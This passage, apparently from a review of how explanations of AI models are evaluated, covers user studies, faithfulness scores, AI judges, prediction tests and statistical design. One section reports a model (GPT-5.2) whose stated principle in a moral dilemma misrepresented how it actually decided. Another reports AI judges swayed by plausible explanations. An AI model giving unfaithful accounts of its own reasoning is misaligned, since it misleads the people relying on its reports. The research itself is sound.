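An explanation that adds relevant information will often beat no explanation in both ratings and performance, as it did for the egg cooker. Ratings are a less reliable guide when people compare two explanations, because one may be easier to read or sound more competent without being more useful. In the meal experiments, people trusted the AI more and were more accurate with explanations than without (although the gain in accuracy may not be real), but they tended to prefer the kind of explanation that was less helpful for catching errors. In the LSAT study, however, ratings also favoured the better of two kinds of written explanation.

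Whether people can use the explanation to check the answer seems to matter even more. According to *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), the main conclusion of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is that explanations mostly don't help people and AI do better together than either would alone, unless they help to verify the answer. For example, a reader can check an argument about a logic question line by line against the question.

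Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. In another experiment, with 100 people, explanations again brought no significant improvement over the AI's answer alone. The results may differ from those of the logic study because a text about shapes is harder to check than an argument in words, but the logic study also used a newer language model, which may account for some of the difference. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation either, because people who read reasons written by experts got only 55.5% of the logic questions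 right.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's solutions to hard science and mathematics problems that they could not check themselves. Half of the solutions were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table gives results for three of the groups, with acceptance of wrong answers calculated from the paper's other figures.

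| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | about 54% | 53.8% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 75% | about 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided ones help people tell right answers from wrong. The results support this, but less clearly than the researchers suggest. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, and a fourth group, which read the model's full reasoning text, also judged 60.4% correctly. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of this size could be due to chance. People rated the reasoning texts and their summaries least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer,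 so here too a poor rating didn't mean poor performance.

Explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give may also help people learn. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that such explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than one-sided explanations did, without lowering accuracy.

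The 2023 surveys had few of the features that make people's opinions of explanations agree with their performance on a task. Assessors chose between competing explanations and couldn't check a proposed cause by looking at it.

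## Are computational scores or AI judges a sounder yardstick?

Unlike the 2023 assessors, a computer can check a proposed cause by removing the highlighted part of the input, running the network again and recording what changes. AI models can also replace the assessors, either by giving an opinion on each explanation or by using it to predict the network's output. Computational scores of this kind depend heavily on settings that researchers choose, and an AI judge's opinion is open to much the same objections as a person's. A prediction is easier to trust because researchers can check it against the network's actual output.

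### Deletion and insertion tests

Suppose the network reads the 5 as a 9 with a score of 0.90, and two techniques rank three patches of the image by importance. For each technique, a deletion test blacks out the patches one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score for "9" after each step.

| Ranking | After one patch | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
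| Technique A: loop, middle, base | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Technique B: base, middle, loop | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Technique A does better, because the score falls sooner when its top-ranked patches disappear. An insertion test instead starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked patches first, so a high average is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result to get a single score, and searches for explanations that maximise it. A high score is then weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the search may have exploited flaws in the test.

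### Inputs unlike the training data

The network was trained on whole digits, so cutting a black square out of one may lower its score because the image is unlike its training data, even if the missing stroke had no influence. Colin and colleagues describe a remedy called ROAR, which retrains the classifier after each removal so that images with gaps are part of its training. But the retrained network may rely on strokes that the original did not use.

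Researchers must also choose what replaces the deleted pixels, and that choice can determine which technique ranks first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 techniques on over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed greatly depending on whether they filled the deleted areas with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels or one of several other fillers.

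They prove that the best technique can change with the filler even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If one pixel has weight 1 and brightness 0.9, and another has weight 2 and brightness 0.2, setting each to zero lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.4 respectively, so the first matters more. Adding the same random amount to each changes the score twice as much for the second pixel, whatever its brightness. Integrated Gradients is among the techniques with the best possible deletion score when the filler is zeros. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, are the best when the filler is noise.

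Colin and colleagues point out that a test that deletes pixels favours techniques that use the same filler as the test. Among the techniques in the 2023 surveys, Integrated Gradients usually compares an image with a black one, while LIME greys out patches. Blacking out the deleted pixels would therefore probably help Integrated Gradients, and greying them out would probably help LIME.

Insertion rankings were much more stable in Picard and colleagues' experiments, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The test begins with an image made entirely of filler, so techniques score well mostly by quickly making the image resemble the training data. With most fillers, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image containing only filler. No existing filler both removed information and kept the images natural. Picard and colleagues propose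 generating a filler for each network, which improves the trade-off.

Deletion tests are even harder to interpret for language models. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, a language model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one is deleted, because it can rely on what it learned in training. It may also change its answer because a comma is missing, or refuse to answer because the text is garbled. They acknowledge that the first case is ambiguous, because if the output stays the same without the highlighted words, the explanation may have been unfaithful.

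Even an accurate deletion test can mislead a reader. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that must recover a quantity $Y$ from two measurements. The first is $X_1 = Y - X_2$, and the second, $X_2$, is noise unrelated to $Y$. The best model adds the two, so that the noise cancels out. If $Y$ is 1 and $X_2$ is 3, then $X_1$ is −2 and the model outputs 1. Setting $X_2$ to zero changes the output to −2, so a deletion test rates $X_2$ as very important, although $X_2$ by itself carries no information about $Y$.

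Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, Integrated Gradients and pixel deletion all assign importance to such features. They conclude that faithfulness isn't enough for purposes such as correcting a model or making scientific discoveries. This seems right about discoveries, but for a tester the argument is more a warning about how to interpret the result, because the model's formula does use $X_2$.

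### Criteria that disagree

Removing features is only one way to define a faithfulness score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three criteria and shows that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The first two apply to explanations that pick out a set of words $R$. If $s$ is the model's score for its output, they are

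$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{text without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(\text{full text}) - s(R \text{ alone})$$

A high comprehensiveness means that the model needed the words. A low sufficiency value means that the words are enough by themselves.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Stupid plot, hardly a masterpiece" a score of 0.90 for "negative". One explanation picks out "stupid" and another picks out "hardly".

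| Word picked out | Score without it | Score for it alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stupid" | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "hardly" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

"Hardly" scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it leaves a review that calls the film a masterpiece, while "stupid" scores higher on sufficiency because it is an insult by itself. Both explanations are partly right, and neither score is a mistake.

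The third criterion, infidelity, also uses the size of the importance scores:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ lists the importance scores and $I$ is a random change to the input $x$. The formula averages the squared difference between the fall in the model's score that the explanation predicts and the fall that occurs. In the example, deleting "stupid" lowers the model's score by 0.05 and deleting "hardly" lowers it by 0.50. If the test deletes one of the two words at random, a technique that gives them importance scores of 0 and 2.00 has an infidelity of 1.13. A technique that gives them 0.30 and 0.25 has an infidelity of 0.06, which is much better. Yet the second technique scores worse on comprehensiveness because it ranks "stupid" above "hardly".

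Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the concept of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so researchers must justify them by the explanation's purpose. A tester who wants to know what to change in the misread 5 so that the network no longer classifies it as a 9 has reason to use comprehensiveness. Sufficiency would suit someone who wants to know which strokes are enough to produce that classification.

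Criteria disagree in practice as well as in theory. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations that highlight single words with explanations that link phrases in two parts of a text, such as a claim and the evidence for it. Single words did better on comprehensiveness and linked phrases on sufficiency. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes a technique that came second and third on deletion for two language models, but did slightly worse on insertion. The paper attributes this to the technique's dense heatmaps, in which a little noise can change how the words rank.

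Some criteria favour a technique by design. One is whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and for a baseline. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, techniques with this property built in pass trivially. Integrated Gradients is one of them, so passing would not be evidence that it explains a misread digit better than LIME does.

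### Do the scores track human results?

If the criteria rank techniques differently, they can't all predict which explanations will help people. Colin and colleagues tested one criterion, the deletion score, in their 2021 study with 1,150 participants. They compared the deletion scores of six techniques with how much each technique improved people's predictions in the husky, leaf and fox tasks. Techniques with better deletion scores were not more useful, and may have been slightly less so. In the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful techniques had some of the best deletion scores.

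The comparison has only 18 data points, six of them from the fox task, where no technique helped. The techniques' ranking by usefulness also changed with the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful for huskies and wolves (1.06, where 1 means no benefit) but among the most useful for leaves (1.13). The result is therefore only weak evidence that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, though it is good evidence that the deletion score can't replace a user study.

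In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a classifier's prediction with an explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. For Grad-CAM heatmaps, their confidence had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap fitted the object in the picture.

That finding is not evidence of faithfulness, because a good fit doesn't show what the network used, or of understanding, because confidence is an opinion. In this case, confidence was also a poor guide to whether a prediction was correct. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps on bird photographs believed 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones.

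Kim and colleagues also gave people a task with a correct answer. Participants saw four possible predictions for a bird, each with its own heatmap but no name, and had to pick the right one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the network's prediction was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their choices had no meaningful relationship with how well the heatmaps fitted the object either.

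Newer evidence on counterfactual explanations supports the same conclusion. Liedeker and colleagues calculated seven common scores, such as how many features had changed, for their 85 explanations and compared them with people's average ratings. Only one correlated noticeably with overall ratings (r = 0.31). It measures how much closer the changed input lies to examples of its new class than to examples of any other. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in size.

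Some correlations for individual topics were larger than the overall figures and ran in opposite directions. Several scores correlated negatively with ratings of explanations about mushrooms (−0.38 to −0.64), while some correlated positively for obesity (0.37 to 0.52). Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom result as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. But participants rated explanations from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless the team reversed the scale first, the negative correlations suggest a preference for more and larger changes.

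The team also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven scores. On average, the predictions were worse than always guessing the mean rating, and adding more scores didn't reliably improve them. But each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, which is little data to learn from. The ratings are also opinions, so a score that fails to match them could still measure something else well.

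The problem may lie more in the scores than in faithfulness itself. When Baer and colleagues controlled how correct their heatmaps were, correctness affected people's predictions, though not at every level.

### AI judges that give opinions

Studies with people are slow and costly, so some researchers use AI models as judges. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) notes that strong language models often agree with human preferences about text. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tested 14 image-reading models in place of the participants in five studies of explanations. Agreement between the models' and the participants' rankings of the explanations varied by model and task.

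A model that reproduced the 2023 choice counts exactly would measure judged understandability more cheaply, but it would provide no new evidence about why the network misread a digit.

Asking a language model to rate faithfulness directly doesn't help much either. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) includes a prompt for this with a scale from 0 to 10, on which up to four points depend on whether the explanation describes a plausible internal reason for the output. The prompt includes an instruction not to reward a persuasive story, but a judge that sees only the input, the output and the explanation can't check what happened inside the model being explained.

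AI judges can be misled even when they have the evidence in front of them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. The images included medical scans and charts. In some conditions, the judges also saw an explanation supporting the answer. Another model wrote both the answers and the explanations. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

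| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as an argument designed to persuade. Explanations also made the judges less likely to reject right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and did not reflect most of the change.

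Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers from its general willingness to accept an answer:

$$d' = z(W) - z(R) \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(R)]$$

$W$ and $R$ are the rates at which the judge rejects wrong and right answers, and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, while a lower $c$ means that the judge accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues analysed each judge separately and also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

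Two controls help to explain the shift. Placebic explanations made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much more likely to reject it. The judges were therefore responding to content that supported the answer, not merely to the presence of extra text.

As a third control, Cai and colleagues tested whether the judges were ignoring the images by replacing them with blank ones for 11 of the judges, in four conditions. Discrimination got worse in 40 of the 44 combinations of judge and condition, so the judges had been using the images. A believable explanation could still change their verdicts, even on 70 easy questions. The judges answered 93% of these correctly when asked directly, but persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

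The averages include very different judges. When the eight open models, all fairly small, saw explanations, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points. Two of the six proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more. Stronger models may therefore be harder to mislead, although Luna accepted more wrong answers on a second set of questions. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points to a loss of 1.0, depending on the judge.

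These judges assessed answers, not explanations, so the study is only indirect evidence about how well AI judges assess explanation quality. However, they had an image that could settle the question, whereas a judge rating faithfulness usually has no comparable evidence to check a convincing explanation against.

### AI models as predictors

An AI model can also take the place of people in a simulation test. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, a language model receives an input, another model's output and an explanation, and predicts the other model's outputs in new situations. The explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

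Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this approach to evaluate the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain characteristics had heart disease, or chose between two actions in a moral dilemma. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a related question that differed in at most two characteristics. They made each prediction once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets.

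The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanations have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. It also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

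Some errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. For two models, the team calculated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would achieve gains of 78% and 91%. The actual gains were about 35%, so most of the remaining errors had other causes.

When a judge uses an explanation to predict a model's answer to a new question, researchers can check the prediction by running the model. They can only compare a judge's opinion of the explanation with other opinions. An explanation that misleads every judge therefore gets a high rating if the judges give opinions, but a lower score if they make predictions, because those predictions turn out to be wrong.

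In one of Mayne and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on, explaining that its principle was not to take active measures. An opinion judge might well have approved of that explanation. But when the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men, and all five predictors, who had read the explanation, got this case wrong. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were misleading in this way, depending on the model.

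A good prediction score still doesn't prove that a model has reported its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Across the five families they compared, the gain in prediction was 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. About nine tenths of the gain came from information that another model could provide without access to the first.

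The remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points was statistically clear in every family. Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt this in principle, because a model writes an explanation by the same process that produces its answers and has no separate view of that process. The results count against the claim that a model's own explanations are no better than an outsider's. But a model could have this advantage without observing its own workings. If it simply works through the question again, it is likely to use the same assumptions, which an outsider may not share.

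The score also depends on the predictor. In Hong and Roth's experiments with yes-or-no questions, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI predictor by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of these gains may come from the predictors answering more questions. Without explanations, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than guessing, apparently because it could decline to answer.

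## How would a study have to be built to support a claim about quality?

In the 2023 digit survey, assessors saw ten misread fives, each with three explanations, and answered one question. With some changes, a similar survey could support much stronger conclusions. The researchers would first have to decide what to claim, because each claim needs its own measure.

| Claim | Measure | Comparison |
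|---|---|---|
| People find the explanation believable | Share of assessors who say it makes sense | Other techniques in the same format |
| It is true of the model | Whether the output changes as the explanation implies | Changes to other parts of the input |
| People can recognise a true explanation | How much more often they accept true explanations than false ones | Equal acceptance of both |
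| It helps people predict the model | Accuracy on new inputs | No explanation, and a false one |
| It helps with a task | Success at the task, such as repairing the network | No explanation, and a false one |

Testing the second claim doesn't require assessors. Choice counts can be evidence of faithfulness only if the third claim holds. The redesigned study covers the first four claims with a survey and a prediction test.

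### Mistakes with a known cause

The researchers can create mistakes whose cause they know. They train a second digit network on images altered to have a small light square in the corner of most nines and few other digits. They then add the square to ordinary fives. If the network reads a five correctly without the square and as a nine with it, the square caused the mistake. This method also produces plenty of misread fives, whereas the original test set had only 11.

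Planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a network uses it, so the researchers have to check. Dembinsky and colleagues tested each of their clothing networks on images where the cue matched the clothing as often as in training, and on images where the cue was random. As the match in training rose from 50% to 95%, accuracy rose on the first set and fell on the second, which showed that the networks relied on the cue. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) studies language models' explanations of their own answers. It runs every question with and without a cue that suggests a wrong answer, and measures how much more often the model gives that answer when the cue is there. Because the suggested answer is wrong, a model that follows the cue can't be mistaken for one that knows the right answer. The square on the fives also suggests a wrong answer, 9.

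Even an irrelevant change can sometimes flip a network's output. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two kinds of block-built animal that differed in leg position. They made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind of animal, trained a network, and then changed one attribute at a time. Changing the colour flipped 7.1% of predictions and changing the shape flipped 3.9%, but changing the background, which was unrelated to the kind of animal, still flipped 2.6%. The attributes differed more clearly in the direction of their effects. A straight-line relationship with colour explained 75% of the variation in how the network's score changed, compared with 31% for shape and under 1% for the background. The digit study should therefore check that the square pushes the network towards 9, not just that it sometimes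 changes the answer.

A study that planted only squares would favour heatmaps, since no feature-map value describes a square in the corner. Some networks should therefore learn a cue such as unusually bold nines, which a feature map can show more easily than a heatmap. A visible square may also make assessors suspicious, a problem Sixt and colleagues saw in earlier datasets with objects pasted onto backgrounds. To counter this, some images should contain a square that the network doesn't use, because squares appeared on random digits in its training data.

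The study also needs natural mistakes, since planted ones may be easier to explain. For the 5 that looks like a 9, the researchers can erase the pixels that close the loop and compare the effect with erasing the same number of stroke pixels elsewhere. For reviews, *UNMASK* (2026) describes a first step that takes little effort, which is to find texts that contain a suspect feature but whose correct label contradicts it, such as positive reviews containing "stupid". If the classifier calls these negative significantly more often than it does when the word is absent, the word is worth testing. Reviews containing "stupid" probably contain other harsh words too, so the researchers still have to change the word and run the classifier again to confirm that it's a cause.

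### False explanations as controls

Assessors should see some false explanations without knowing which ones they are. Three kinds are useful:

- **An explanation of another input.** The heatmap or feature values come from a different 5. Assessors who accept these as often as the right ones aren't connecting the explanation to the image.
- **A heatmap from a network with random weights.** This is harder to spot. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels no weight whatever the network has learned, so even this heatmap marks only the strokes of the digit. Feature maps can't have this control, because their values don't depend on the network.
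- **An empty explanation**, such as "The computer found features that resembled a 9". Shymanski and colleagues recommend this kind as a baseline in place of no explanation. They argue that almost any explanation will look better than none, whereas a comparison with an empty one reveals whether assessors respond to the content.

The false explanations must look as good as the true ones. Baer and colleagues did this by moving the highlighted region while keeping its colour, smoothness and general appearance the same. Researchers also have to check every explanation against the confirmed cause, because a heatmap borrowed from another image of a 5 may happen to mark the correct loop, and a technique's own heatmap may miss it.

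Suppose that assessors accept 60% of the true explanations and 45% of the false ones. Researchers need both rates to apply Bayes' rule, and they couldn't get them from the 2023 survey. If an explanation is as likely to be true as false, one assessor's acceptance raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 57%. That is weak evidence, but the researchers would know its strength.

### What the assessor sees

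Each survey question should name the network's answer, for example "The computer read this 5 as a 9". Kim and colleagues withheld such labels because their participants had to pick the correct prediction and might have used their own knowledge instead of the explanations. Assessors in the survey already know that the output is wrong, so the label can't reveal this to them, but it should stay hidden in the prediction test.

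Format is harder to equalise. Bhusal and colleagues kept it constant by using one heatmap technique on three networks, without telling participants which network was which. A study that compares techniques can't do that, but it can add up the Integrated Gradients values within each of LIME's patches and show the totals as patches. If assessors like this version as much as the original, fine detail wasn't why they liked the original. A feature map should show where each value falls among the values for ordinary fives, so that assessors can tell whether a slant is unusual.

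Researchers disagree about how far to adapt techniques for a study. Kim and colleagues greatly simplified a technique whose decision tree had 511 nodes, because people in pilot studies found it overwhelming. Colin and colleagues object that complexity is a property of an explanation, and that removing it makes the comparison unfair. A study should present all explanations in the same format if its aim is to find out which technique identifies better causes, but it should show each tool unmodified if its aim is to find out which one a tester should install.

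Each assessor should see the images and explanations in a separately randomised order. If an image appears with both true and false explanations, nobody should see both versions, because the contrast would reveal the study's purpose. The user study for *FaCT* (2025), a model that explains its decisions through visual concepts, divided 460 questions among ten groups so that nobody saw the same concept both with and without highlighting. But the study had only 38 complete responses, so about four people answered each question.

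The assessor then answers yes or no to two questions about each explanation:

1. Does this make sense as a reason for reading the 5 as a 9?
2. Would the computer's answer change without this?

The first question is a matter of opinion, but the second has a correct answer, which the researchers find by changing the image and running the network. For a feature map, "without this" could mean straightening a slanted digit. Levy and colleagues' questions about removal worked the same way. By answering yes to the first question and no to the second, assessors can say that an explanation is believable but probably wrong. The 2023 survey gave assessors no way to say this.

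*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also separated two such judgements. Three annotators rated a chatbot's answers about explanations for factual correctness and for understandability. The trained chatbot was more accurate than an untrained version on every type of question, but it was more understandable mainly on questions about the explanation on the screen. One overall rating would have hidden that difference. In the digit survey, an assessor's first answer may still influence the second, so half of the assessors should get the questions in reverse order.

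### The prediction test

A separate set of participants takes the prediction test. They study 20 fives with the network's answers, then see 20 new fives without explanations and say whether the network read each one correctly. The network misread half of the new fives, so guessing would score about 50%. The participants are split into five groups: one for each technique, one with false explanations and one with no explanations.

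A study needs both of the last two groups to test whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which retells the experiments by Colin and colleagues, concludes that it is, based on the heatmaps computed without the model. The scores only partly support this, since those heatmaps did slightly better than no explanation in one of the three tasks.

The test shouldn't depend on 20 particular images. Arora and colleagues randomly divided participants into five cohorts with different test items, so that a few unusual items couldn't determine the result. Their editing task would also suit digits. Participants would erase a few pixels to make the network classify the image as a 5, and the change in the network's score would show whether they know which strokes matter.

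To support a claim about repair, the researchers would need to run another experiment. Testers could use the explanations to choose extra training images, and the researchers could then measure the retrained network's error rate on new digits.

### The analysis

The survey yields many answers from the same people about the same images. A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of repetition into account:

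$$\ln\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \beta_k + \gamma_k t_{ijk} + a_i + a_{ik} + q_j + q_{jk}$$

Here $p_{ijk}$ is the probability that assessor $i$ accepts technique $k$'s explanation on question $j$. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The variable $t_{ijk}$ is 1 if the explanation matches the confirmed cause and 0 if it doesn't. So $\beta_k$ measures how readily people accept false explanations in the style of technique $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much more readily they accept true ones. If acceptance is 45% for false explanations and 60% for true ones, $\gamma_k$ is about 0.6.

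The other four terms are random effects, modelled as draws from normal distributions centred on zero. The term $a_i$ represents how readily an assessor accepts explanations in general, and $a_{ik}$ how much they favour a particular technique. Similarly, $q_j$ represents how easy a mistake is to explain, and $q_{jk}$ how well it suits a particular technique. The term $q_{jk}$ matters most here, because the count for Integrated Gradients ranged from 1 to 23 across the ten digits. Without it, the model would give a technique the same advantage on every image, and its intervals would be too narrow. The gap between true and false explanations can also vary by person and image, so a full analysis includes random effects for $\gamma_k$ too. To compare how believable the techniques' own explanations are, the researchers can fit the model to those alone and leave out $t$.

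Published studies often include only some of these terms. Arora and colleagues used a random effect for the cohort. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, gave each item a random effect in their main model and tried more flexible versions as a check. They asked language models, acting as judges, to estimate how far off an energy forecast was. Accuracy went from 41.7% to 39.2% when a written explanation was added to the data, with an odds ratio of 0.83 and a 95% interval from 0.47 to 1.48. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and the interval extends well to either side of it, so the explanation may have done considerable harm or been fairly useful.

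The researchers should report agreement separately for each technique and each of the two questions, with the raw percentage beside kappa. They should also report the share of correct answers to the second question, because people can agree on the wrong cause.

Researchers should register their plan publicly before collecting data, as Baer and colleagues and Levy and colleagues did. A study with three pairs of techniques, two systems and four measures can make 24 comparisons. Even if none of the differences were real, testing each at the 5% level would produce about one significant result on average. The plan should include the main comparison, the formula, the rules for excluding participants and the smallest difference that matters. Baer and colleagues set that difference at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions, so they could distinguish an inconclusive result from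 evidence that any fall in accuracy was small.

### How many images?

In the digit survey, Integrated Gradients led feature maps by an average of 1.6 assessors per question, with a standard deviation of 8.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size with a 5% test, the number of questions has to be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2}{d^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 8.24^2}{1.6^2} \approx 208$$

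where $s$ is the standard deviation and $d$ is the lead. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% test and the 80% chance. A small correction for estimating $s$ brings the total to about 210, or 21 times as many as the survey had.

More assessors would hardly reduce this number. In 110 of the 290 answers, the assessor chose exactly one of these two techniques. From this and the counts per question, chance variation among assessors accounts for only about 9 of the variance of 68 (8.24²). The rest comes from real differences between images, which leads to the following options:

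| Assessors per image | Images needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 340 | 1,700 |
| 12 | about 250 | 3,000 |
| 29 | about 210 | 6,000 |
| Unlimited | about 180 | – |

Having a few assessors judge each of many images is much more efficient. The study in the second row is feasible with existing material, since Zohdinasab and colleagues collected 250 misread fives for their comparison of groupings. But nearly all of those are artificial, so the result would apply mainly to mistakes on artificial images. The estimates also leave out assessors' stable preferences for a technique, which can't be worked out from the published counts. If these preferences are strong, the study needs more people, even for the same number of answers.

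The figure of 210 is uncertain because ten questions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 5.7 to 15, which corresponds to anywhere from 100 to 700 questions. The new answer format would change the spread too, so the researchers should run a pilot first. They should also consider whether a lead of 1.6 assessors in 29, or 5.5 percentage points, is worth detecting. If only a lead of 4 in 29 would affect anyone's choice of technique, about 35 questions would be enough.

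The prediction test needs a similar calculation, based on the number of people instead of images. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would let them detect a difference of 8.6 points if the standard deviation was .173. Scores in the two groups with the most accurate heatmaps varied more than they had assumed. This raised the detectable difference to about 10 points, which helps explain why the comparison between those groups was inconclusive.

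### Costs and smaller studies

Paying participants is not the main obstacle. Baer and colleagues paid 200 people £3 each, or £600 in total. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one technique on one task at about $50. In the redesigned survey, 12 people per image would see the techniques' own explanations and another 12 would see false ones. This would require 6,000 answers, which 300 people could provide by judging 20 images each. At 90 seconds per image and the £11 an hour that Levy and colleagues paid, the survey would cost £1,650. The prediction test would add £750 for five groups of 50 people, paid £3 per person. The planted mistakes, platform fees and pilots would cost extra, and software engineers would expect more than £11 an hour.

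The larger demand is probably on the researchers' own time. They have to train the extra networks, confirm each cause and test the questions until people understand them. Sixt and colleagues ran more than ten pilot studies before their main study of 240 participants.

A small study can still support some claims. With ten images and the same spread, a survey can reliably detect an average lead of about 8 assessors in 29. It can also report results for those ten images alone, such as that 23 of 29 assessors accepted the heatmap of the loop. And a few confirmed cases can disprove a general claim. For example, if most assessors reject a heatmap that marks the planted square, rejection doesn't prove that an explanation is false.

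*Two4Two* (2021) reports a study of this size, in which 30 people looked for a network's planted cues in similar pictures of block-built animals. 83% said that the network used the position of the limbs, 43% noticed that it used colour, and 47% noticed rotation. With 30 people, the confidence interval for colour runs from about 25% to 63%, so the study can't show which of the two subtler cues was easier to find. But 90% of participants rejected one attribute that the network didn't use and 83% rejected another, so they weren't just agreeing with every suggestion.
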